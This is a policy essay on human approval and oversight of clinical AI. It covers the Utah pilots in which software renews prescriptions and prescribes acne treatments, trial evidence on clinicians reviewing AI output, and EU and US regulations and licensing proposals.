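Trials of doctors working with language models give only a rough idea of this balance. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored well above the physicians who could consult it. If those physicians had been approving GPT-4's answers, they would have spoiled far more of them than they corrected. But they were solving the cases themselves, with a chatbot they could ignore, and GPT-4 is an old model.

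Everett and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing approval in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a customised GPT model each assessed a written case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% when they used conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The gap between the AI alone and clinicians working with it was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't prove that clinicians made the AI's answers worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them. The order also made no significant difference, which slightly weakens the case for having doctors commit to a view before they see the software's.

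*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured harm instead of correct diagnoses, using 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The best AI models gave safer advice than generalist physicians. Most of the models' harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. Omissions are hard for an approver to catch because no recommendation appears on the screen to reject.

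Google's g-AMIE system interviews the patient by text without giving individual medical advice, then drafts a diagnosis and a plan. A primary care doctor edits and approves these before the patient receives them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. The supervising doctors made better decisions after g-AMIE's interviews than after interviews by nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other doctors working under the same restrictions. Those clinicians were not used to the restrictions, which gave the software an advantage. The study suggests that approving every case can take less of a doctor's time than a full consultation, but it does not establish how many of the software's errors the doctors removed.

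Tests that use written cases or actors leave out much of what might make a doctor's approval worthwhile. Someone has already chosen the relevant facts for a written case, whereas real patients leave things out, as people did with the chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues. A doctor who knows the patient might notice what is missing and phone her. A trial with a few hundred answers is also too small to measure an error that happens once in 500 cases. Studying these problems requires data from real patients, which Utah has begun to provide.

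### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) described Doctronic, a telehealth company, as the first whose AI could legally prescribe routine refills. The terms are in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which is titled a draft but was signed by both sides in October 2025.

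A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, in case a doctor has changed the dose. She then answers questions about whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the software's guidelines, it approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply and sends the renewal to her pharmacy. It refers doubtful cases to a doctor. The software may renew about 190 drugs, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

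Doctronic must first tell the patient that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can send any renewal back to a doctor. Patients therefore have a clearer chance to refuse this software than they have with much of the software hospitals use.

Under the agreement, human review decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals itself and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The software moves from A2 to A3, bounded delegated action, when the second phase begins.

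Before the pilot, the company's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included both company founders. Doctronic's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the consultations. That is encouraging, but treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug she has taken for years. In section 6.5, WHO calls for compelling evidence about the particular decision that people hand over, and a study of urgent care does not provide it.

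### Who answers for a renewal

Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the contract. It made a similar promise to clinicians whose only part in a renewal is being its named prescriber. In the later phases, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw it and whom the state has agreed not to discipline for that. This avoids Elish's moral crumple zone, because the doctor doesn't take the blame for software she doesn't control. But the patient can learn very little from her name on the label about who answers for the decision.

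The agreement gives that responsibility to the company and leaves patients free to sue it. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found one clause in the company's terms of service that denied any liability for malpractice and another that capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May 2026 memo, the office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

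Michelle Mello of Stanford also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. So a company can be held accountable for software that acts without a doctor's approval, but someone has to write that accountability into the contract and check that the company's small print doesn't remove it.

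### The medical board's letter and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They wrote that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment so that the prescriber can adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without that assessment, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

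The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that the software carries out such an assessment in every phase. It also argues that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision.

That is a good reason not to suspend a pilot in its first phase, but it does not justify the later phases, whose purpose is to remove that review. The officials promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving on, so reaching 250 patients should not be enough by itself.

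The objections still had some effect. The May memo proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several others. For example, before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the software would have to ask about bleeding and planned surgery, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

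### The first five months of renewals

According to Fierce Healthcare's account of the state's data sheet for the pilot's first five months, the first physician to review a renewal recommended by the software agreed with it in 91% of cases and asked for more information in the rest. A second physician then reviewed the queried cases, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Reports of the pilot's early results cite one or the other of these data sheet figures as the share of recommended renewals that physicians endorsed.

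At these percentages, for every 1,000 requests, the software recommended about 720 renewals and referred the other 280 patients to a doctor. The first physician endorsed about 655 of the 720 and queried the other 65. The second physician would have approved about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither was ready to approve. Physicians also thought about 87 of the 280 referrals were overcautious.

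The 91% is the better measure of what approval does, because in ordinary use one doctor reviews each case. The 97% includes every renewal that either doctor endorsed, so asking a third doctor could raise the figure but not lower it.

Neither percentage measures safety. The second physicians examined only the renewals that the first had queried, so they could not find mistakes among the 655 that the first had let through. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and knew what the software had recommended, which makes automation bias likely. The state could check for this bias by secretly adding some unsafe renewals to the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. The state has started an independent review of the results.

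Case-by-case approval held back 65 of the 720 recommended renewals. A second doctor agreed that 22 of them needed more information but thought the other 43 were ready to approve. Some of those 43 patients may have waited unnecessarily, but nobody can tell which doctor was right without knowing what happened to them.

Doctors still approve every renewal, according to the latest accounts of the pilot. The Associated Press reported this in July, in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and said the company expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was in its first phase after seven months. It said the company would check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The state could have agreed to the smaller sample without a new contract, because the director of the AI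 office can amend the company's protocol in writing. If it has, it should publish the change.

### Nolla's first prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals, which continue a clinician's earlier decision, and let software make the first decision. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face, scores the acne, takes a medical history and chooses among eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it.

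Acne treatments carry much smaller risks than heart drugs. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the products are available without a prescription. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that only adults with mild to moderate acne qualify, excluding those who are pregnant or have weak immune systems. Pills, including isotretinoin, are also excluded. Nolla must report any adverse event to the state within 24 hours.

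Doctors review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them. They review prescriptions for the next 400 patients weekly, after the app has sent them. They then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Utah seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic, because Nolla met the medical board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

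*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets the pilot's length at twelve months from the day the app becomes available. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by two more companies, Legion and August AI. August AI would renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness would offer therapy for pelvic floor problems. HealthDay reports that August AI and Expect Fitness need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is a better safeguard than setting a fixed number of patients, provided the regulators have enough evidence to decide.

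### How much a clean record proves

Even if Doctronic completes its first 250 cases without serious harm to any patient, the true rate of serious harm could be above zero, because a rare event may well not occur in 250 cases. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no serious harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 250 cases, this rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. A program that seriously harmed 12 in every 1,000 patients would therefore have about a 1-in-20 chance of seriously harming none in its first 250 cases.

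The same calculation applies to each stage of the two pilots, counting one case per patient:

| Stage completed | Patients so far | Highest plausible rate of serious harm after none |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nolla, approval beforehand | 100 | 3% |
| Doctronic, approval beforehand | 250 | 1.2% |
| Nolla, weekly review | 500 | 0.6% |
| Doctronic, full review afterwards | 1,250 | 0.24% |

Most people could probably accept this uncertainty for an acne cream, since serious harm is unlikely whatever the software does, but 1.2% would be intolerable for blood thinners. The 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. The state could learn a lot about the most common blood-pressure tablets and nothing about a rarer, riskier drug. Becker's describes a different rule, under which doctors would review 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That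 would be a much better test, but the figure in the signed agreement is 250 patients in total.

A first phase without harm also doesn't show how the software would do alone, because doctors approve every renewal and can stop the dangerous ones. To learn that, the state needs to know what would have happened to patients if doctors hadn't stopped their renewals. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and said that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as posing anything from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Those ratings are more relevant than the absence of serious incidents, though it would be better if someone outside the company had made them.

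The software may also change. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its referrals overcautious. Patients would wait less, but results from the current version would be weaker evidence about the new one. TechTarget reports that Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny again. One answer would be to restart the count of approved cases whenever the company changes what the software may approve.

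Rare errors become hard to find once doctors check only a sample. Suppose Nolla's app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a particular mistake once in 500, and doctors check a random 100 each month. The chance that all 100 are free of the mistake is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the doctors have about an 18% chance of seeing it that month. Over six months, their chance rises to about 70%, but by then the app will have made the mistake about 12 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, they would need to check about 1,500 prescriptions.

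A larger sample would help, and so would choosing cases better. Doctors could check every renewal of a blood thinner and every patient who later goes to hospital, along with a random sample of the rest. They would still need the random sample because they can't target kinds of mistakes they haven't anticipated.

### Federal law

Utah can promise not to enforce its own rules, but it cannot waive federal law, which both agreements leave in force. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. In the first phase of each pilot, a licensed doctor approves every prescription, which arguably satisfies the Act. Once the software sends prescriptions by itself, the only licensed person involved may be a named prescriber who never saw the case.

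Utah agreed not to punish the company for acting without a licence. Supporters can argue that the state was entitled to let software prescribe because states decide who may practise medicine, but this argument would be more persuasive if Utah had licensed the software.

The other federal question is whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA permission. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA. Some experts believe the software directly affects medical decisions and so falls under the agency's authority. Becker's reported that the FDA declined to comment in January and said the matter was outside its purview. By July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*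 (2026).

Federal oversight is uneven. LumineticsCore, which only decides whether someone should see an eye specialist, went through FDA review with a trial of 900 people. But the FDA has so far left Utah to judge a program that renews prescriptions for blood thinners. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might keep deferring to the states, as it has over medical marijuana, or might eventually require authorisation. A company that relies on the FDA's restraint takes a legal risk, because the agency can reverse a decision not to enforce the law.

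### Missing records and the case for access

The medical board's clinical objection is strongest when the danger comes from something the patient doesn't know. Suppose a woman takes chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, and a recent blood test showed that her potassium was low. Surescripts shows only that she collected her tablets on time. She feels well, has not heard about the result and answers every question honestly, so the software renews the prescription.

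The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts much of this in its memo. It explains that a full medical record gives a clinical history, while Surescripts holds a list of filled prescriptions. The difference matters most for long-term conditions, which Doctronic's drugs mainly treat. The office recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but not refuse those who decline, partly because Doctronic's drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the office also proposes laboratory requirements for chlorthalidone and for blood thinners on that list, which suggests that the exclusion was incomplete.

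A doctor who approved the renewal using only the information the software had would probably miss the low potassium too. Case-by-case approval would protect this woman only if the reviewer could see her test results, and software with access to those results might well detect the problem itself. Her usual doctor knows the result but may not know about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber and leaves that to patients, although the renewal appears in Surescripts. Sending that doctor a message would take little effort and could alert the person best placed to object.

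In reply, the company's founders argue that delay is more dangerous than automation and that "the status quo is the biggest risk", as Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* reports. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to the state's memo, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Renewals by doctors also often fall short of the ideal, according to the memo. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests. A patient whose only realistic alternatives are a hurried renewal or no medication may be better off with a program that at least asks about side effects.

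The founders also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. That figure includes people who cannot afford their drugs, forget them or stop because of side effects. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, including the cost. Faster renewals could therefore solve only part of the problem. The state has anecdotes of benefits such as service at night and in several languages, but no robust evidence yet.

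Most of those benefits would remain if a doctor still approved each renewal. A patient can already apply at midnight and have a physician approve the renewal the next day, which is soon enough for anyone with a few tablets left. Better access is therefore a stronger reason to offer online renewals than to drop the doctor's approval. To justify dropping it, Doctronic would need to show that waiting for the doctor causes missed doses, or that paying the doctor makes the service too expensive for people who need it.

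If each approval takes three minutes, a doctor needs 36 hours to review the 720 renewals that the software recommends from every 1,000 requests. In that time, the doctor would hold back 22 renewals that two doctors would question, or one for about every hour and forty minutes of work. That time is well spent if one of the 22 is a blood thinner for someone who has started bleeding, but not if all of them are allergy tablets. Utah could therefore end the approval requirement one drug at a time, starting with drugs for which a wrong renewal does little harm, and keep it for blood thinners long after the first 250 patients.

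## What laws and professional bodies require

Utah's agreements bind only the companies that signed them. Most hospitals, insurers and software developers work under general laws, which differ on what counts as human control. Some require software that a person can oversee, and others require a professional to make the decision. One proposal aimed at American state legislatures would license companies whose software decides by itself.

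A reviewer who approves 300 of a program's outputs in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each. That is ten times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on a PxDx refusal, but still too short to open and read a patient's record. Such a review may well be legal, even though it is not meaningful oversight.

### A system that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The developer must also help that person stay aware of automation bias.

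An override button only helps if someone competent is there to use it, so Article 26 gives duties to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. According to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*, a hospital must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. It must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Breaking these rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

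To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs time as well as competence and authority, but Article 26 doesn't mention time. A court could reasonably hold that a reviewer with 12 seconds per case lacks "the necessary support", but no court has had the chance to rule on this.

The Act requires human control of the system, but neither article requires a person to approve each case. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy, so a program like ChestLink can sign off normal X-rays alone if people can monitor it and step in.

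Under the EU AI Act, medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, but not the lowest class of device, which manufacturers can certify themselves. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, such as emergency triage.

### When the European duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, set this date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems classed as high-risk under Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027. Hospitals should check the date of any advice they use, since Dennstädt and colleagues, writing in June 2026, still gave August 2026 as the deadline.

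A triage program may be both a medical device and on the Annex III list. The Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure the program's developer should follow, but the article on dates does not specify which of the two deadlines applies, so a cautious hospital would prepare for the earlier one.

Many systems already in use may remain exempt for longer. The Act will not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If Sectra made no significant change to ChestLink after August 2028, a private clinic could buy a new copy in 2031 and have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

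The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply. It has no such power over Article 26, so a hospital would still have to appoint a competent overseer even if device law replaced the rules on design. A separate duty to train staff has been weakened from ensuring that they know enough about AI to taking measures to support their learning, and organisations need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

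In December 2025, the Commission proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act, but the Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. A pending revision of the device rules still includes the idea, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains, so the duties could change again before they begin.

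In an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for the Act. The delay to the original timetable gives unprepared hospitals time to train overseers, but patients have to wait longer for the Act's protection.

### A professional who can check the basis

American law relies partly on the doctor's ability to check. Under a 2016 statute, some decision support is not a medical device, so its developer can sell it without FDA review. The FDA explained its reading of the statute in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. The software has to meet four conditions:

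- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

LumineticsCore fails the first condition because it analyzes photographs of the eye. A program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's notes and shows the guideline it used could meet all four conditions.

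The 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives only one recommendation. The 2022 version expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. In simple cases, this spares developers from listing bad options that wouldn't help anyone. But WHO's experts had suggested ranked options as a way to keep people in control, and the new policy lets the developer decide when a doctor needs to see only one.

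The fourth condition is also limited, because it covers what the developer intends and what the software makes possible, not what doctors do. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation. If a developer does this well but sells the software to a hospital whose doctors have 12 seconds per case, the software remains exempt and the doctors have broken no FDA rule.

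The FDA does not exempt software meant for time-critical decisions, because a doctor may not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. But a hospital can create the same time pressure in routine decisions by giving one doctor too many of them. There is also good evidence that giving doctors a chance to check the software is not enough. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians were trained in AI and free to ignore ChatGPT, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Developers can claim the exemption without running a similar trial to test whether doctors notice the software's mistakes.

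If a developer claims the exemption wrongly, the FDA can treat the software as an unauthorised device, send a warning letter or go to court to stop sales. These sanctions apply only to developers that misjudge their product, so nobody is sanctioned for skipping a review.

### A doctor who must decide before an insurer refuses

California's SB 1120 has been in force since January 2025. It covers health plans and disability insurers that use AI to judge whether care is necessary, as Morgan Lewis' *Ain't Done Yet* (2025) notes. The software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software must not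 rely solely on data about groups of patients.

State regulators can fine an insurer that breaks these rules, and a health plan that breaks them wilfully commits a crime. Listing what a doctor must consider before refusing care makes the law easier to enforce. An investigator who finds that a doctor refused care without opening the file doesn't need to prove that the refusal was medically wrong.

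Other states have passed similar laws. In Arizona, an insurer's medical director must individually review a refusal on medical grounds and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. A strict reading of the Texas rule would cover a program that only recommends refusal. Arizona permits such a program if the medical director then exercises independent judgment. Most of these laws still let insurers use AI as an aid or to approve care faster, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025).

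Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense because a mistaken refusal can leave a patient without care, and most patients never appeal. A mistaken approval may waste money or lead to unnecessary treatment, but the patient's own doctor has at least recommended it.

Federal law generally overrides state laws for Medicare Advantage plans and for many employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has set limits on how plans use AI in prior authorisation (Holland & Knight, 2026). Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review the case, and the plan must base its decision on the individual patient. CMS explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long someone will need a nursing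 facility, but may not end coverage because of the prediction alone. It must first check the patient's condition.

CMS can fine a plan or stop it from enrolling new members. Its rule targets the practice that plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of. But the rule would not stop a prediction from affecting when staff review a patient, before a doctor makes a genuine decision. UnitedHealth's own account of nH Predict leaves this subtler influence possible.

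CMS has also brought AI into traditional Medicare, the public alternative to those private plans. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation before January 2026, when CMS began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Software can approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one.

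The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for unnecessary care. CMS adjusts their pay for quality and lets doctors resubmit a refused request. Even so, the clinician who is meant to check the software works for a company that profits from refusals. A reviewer with a licence, enough time and the full record can still have little incentive to disagree with the software.

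### Rules for clinicians and therapists

Texas also regulates practitioners who use AI in diagnosis or treatment, under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, but accounts of what the law requires differ. LexBlog's *New Year, New AI Rules* (2026) reports that the practitioner must personally review all AI-generated content or recommendations before making a clinical decision. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a narrower duty, which is to review the records that AI created, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Under the AMA's reading, a doctor could comply by proofreading a note without checking the diagnosis in it.

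California legislators softened bill AB 1979 during 2026. The April version would have barred hospitals and clinics from basing a clinical decision solely on software, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). It also required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when approving such a decision. By July, the bill required only "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgement, according to a later analysis by the board.

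The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. The change matters for nurses like Melissa Beebe, who feared discipline if she didn't follow a sepsis alert. Even the weaker version might help her, because a hospital that punishes nurses for not following alerts is hardly preserving their ability to judge. It would do little about a doctor who is free to disagree with the software but never looks closely enough to do so.

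Illinois went further for psychotherapy with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may suggest a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves the plan. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. A California bill, SB 903, would also restrict the use of AI in psychotherapy (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026).

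The ban protects people from programs that are presented as therapists but miss signs of suicidal intent. It also strengthens professionals' control and somewhat reduces patients' autonomy, since an informed adult can't choose AI therapy from a licensed clinic, even if the alternative is months on a waiting list. The law may lead people to use general chatbots instead, which may fall outside the ban because their makers don't claim to offer therapy.

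### Supervision over the system's life

WHO's experts described another approach, called "human warranty", in which professionals, patients and designers together identify where people should supervise an algorithm, both during development and after hospitals start to use it. They can then check whether the algorithm remains medically effective and ethically acceptable as it changes. The idea developed in France, where supporters have proposed panels that review a selection of cases.

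A panel like this could detect problems that an individual doctor would miss. Suppose that every three months it compares 200 of a program's chest X-ray results with readings by independent radiologists. If the program starts to miss more pneumonia after an update, the panel might notice and can ask the hospital to stop using it. This wouldn't help the patients whose X-rays the program had already misread.

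France's bioethics law of August 2021 added an article to the public health code on devices that use machine learning. A professional who uses such a device must ensure that the patient knows about it and learns of the result. Developers must ensure that users can understand how the device works. Supporters commonly call this article the human warranty, but it leaves most supervision to voluntary practice. It doesn't require hospitals to set up review panels, and it sets no penalty of its own.

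### A licence for the company behind the software

All these rules assume that a human professional remains responsible for care. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license AI services as a new kind of healthcare provider. The company that runs the software would hold the licence. At the highest licence level, the software could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case, though it could not prescribe controlled substances.

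The August version of Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) sets out the full model law. A new company would get a two-year provisional licence. To earn a full licence, it would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. The state could limit its patient numbers at first, or require doctors to confirm a set number of cases, much as Utah does. The company would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and a physician as medical director. It would report on its performance each year, and the state could fine it or suspend its licence.

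Cicero argues that states should regulate AI that gives medical advice, because patients already use it and have no recourse when it goes wrong. This is a serious argument, given how many people consult chatbots about their health. But the model law would leave much of this unregulated, because it exempts software that only gives advice, even directly to patients, if the condition is not critical or time-sensitive. A chatbot that suggests a cause for someone's back pain, for example, would need no licence.

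Several provisions also make it hard for a state to refuse or restrict these services. If the regulator has not decided within 90 days of a complete application, or 120 if the company's research needs an ethics review, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days. It only has to swear that it meets the minimum requirements. A new rule that materially restricts these services needs the votes of two-thirds of a nine-member advisory board, so any four members could block it. The regulator must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. Such evidence is scarce when a service is new, which is when a restriction would be most useful.

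The sickest patients could get access to treatment before the evidence has been gathered. A company limited in how many patients it can treat, or where, could still treat anyone who consents and has a doctor's referral or attestation of high need. High need includes terminal illness and severe or multiple chronic conditions. These patients may benefit most, but they are also more likely to die from a mistake.

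According to Cicero's summary, patients keep their right to human review. Under the law's text, they can request a review, possibly at extra cost, if the software acts under supervision. If it is fully autonomous, they are only told that they can seek care from a human provider instead. Patients would therefore be least able to contest decisions in which no human took part. For example, a patient who thinks an autonomous service wrongly refused her a drug could pay for a second opinion, but she could not make the company have a person reconsider.

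The company must keep each version of its software for two years so that investigators can replay a decision, and it must keep its insurance for a year beyond the time limit for malpractice claims. A patient who discovers the harm late might therefore find that the company is still insured but no longer has the software version needed as evidence.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that Cicero posted a revised version in September that keeps the automatic licence and the two-thirds rule. It would cap the damages that companies on a provisional licence pay for harms such as pain and suffering. The medical director would not be automatically liable for what the software does. This protects one doctor from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it also means that no individual professional has to answer for a harmful decision.

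Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would have created a "board of autonomous medical practice". The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted the text as a draft for its members to debate, under the title *Clinical AI Services Act*. Nurses and physicians have objected that it would weaken patient protections and erode the relationships that good care depends on, according to *Healthcare workers warn* from AFT, a union that represents health workers.

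Some critics also want licensing, but by the federal government. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, researcher Bressman warns that separate state policies will serve nobody well and calls for a centralised approach. Another researcher, Bergman, proposes a federal office, funded by developer fees, that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard.

### What professional bodies want

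The AMA's October 2026 framework, under which AI can earn clinical authority, also uses the term "licensure". Nonalgorithmic reports that a footnote defines this as permission for a system to work in a defined clinical role, "not licensure to practice medicine". Under the AMA's approach, a program might get permission only to renew blood-pressure tablets, whereas under Cicero's, a company becomes a provider and its scope covers whatever its software has been validated as competent to do within its class of licence.

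In a brief on liability later that month, the AMA proposed dividing responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for the AI's design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. A doctor whose employer makes her approve 300 outputs an hour could cite this principle in her defence, but the brief is a position paper and no court has to follow it.

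The World Medical Association, which brings together national medical associations, is more cautious. In a statement adopted in Porto in October 2025, it prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it wants AI to support doctors, not replace them. It calls for a physician in the loop who has the final say over clinical decisions. This allows AI up to level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, where a doctor releases each order, while the AMA's framework leaves room for A3. The two bodies differ in the same way as the two readings of WHO's "full control".

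Neither can enforce its position. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has more influence over them, and it published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* recommends human review as a baseline for any AI that affects patients, partly because of evidence that clinicians often fail to catch AI's errors. That evidence is a good reason to improve the conditions reviewers work in, but an odd reason to rely on review. Tambone and colleagues draw a better conclusion, that oversight requires competence and independent judgement, not just a person's presence.

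### Three hundred approvals an hour

The reviewer with 12 seconds per case would break surprisingly few of these rules.

| Rule | Is it a breach? | Who would answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, if the software lets a reviewer examine and override each output | The developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Arguably, from August 2028 for medical devices, if the hospital gave the reviewer too little time | The hospital |
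| FDA exemption for decision support | No, because the software still makes a review possible | Nobody |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes, if the outputs refuse care, but not if they approve it | The insurer |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Very probably for refusals on medical grounds | The insurer |
| Texas's SB 1188 | Probably, if the reviewer is the treating practitioner and the outputs are clinical records | The practitioner |
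| Illinois's therapy law | Probably, if the outputs are treatment plans | The therapist |
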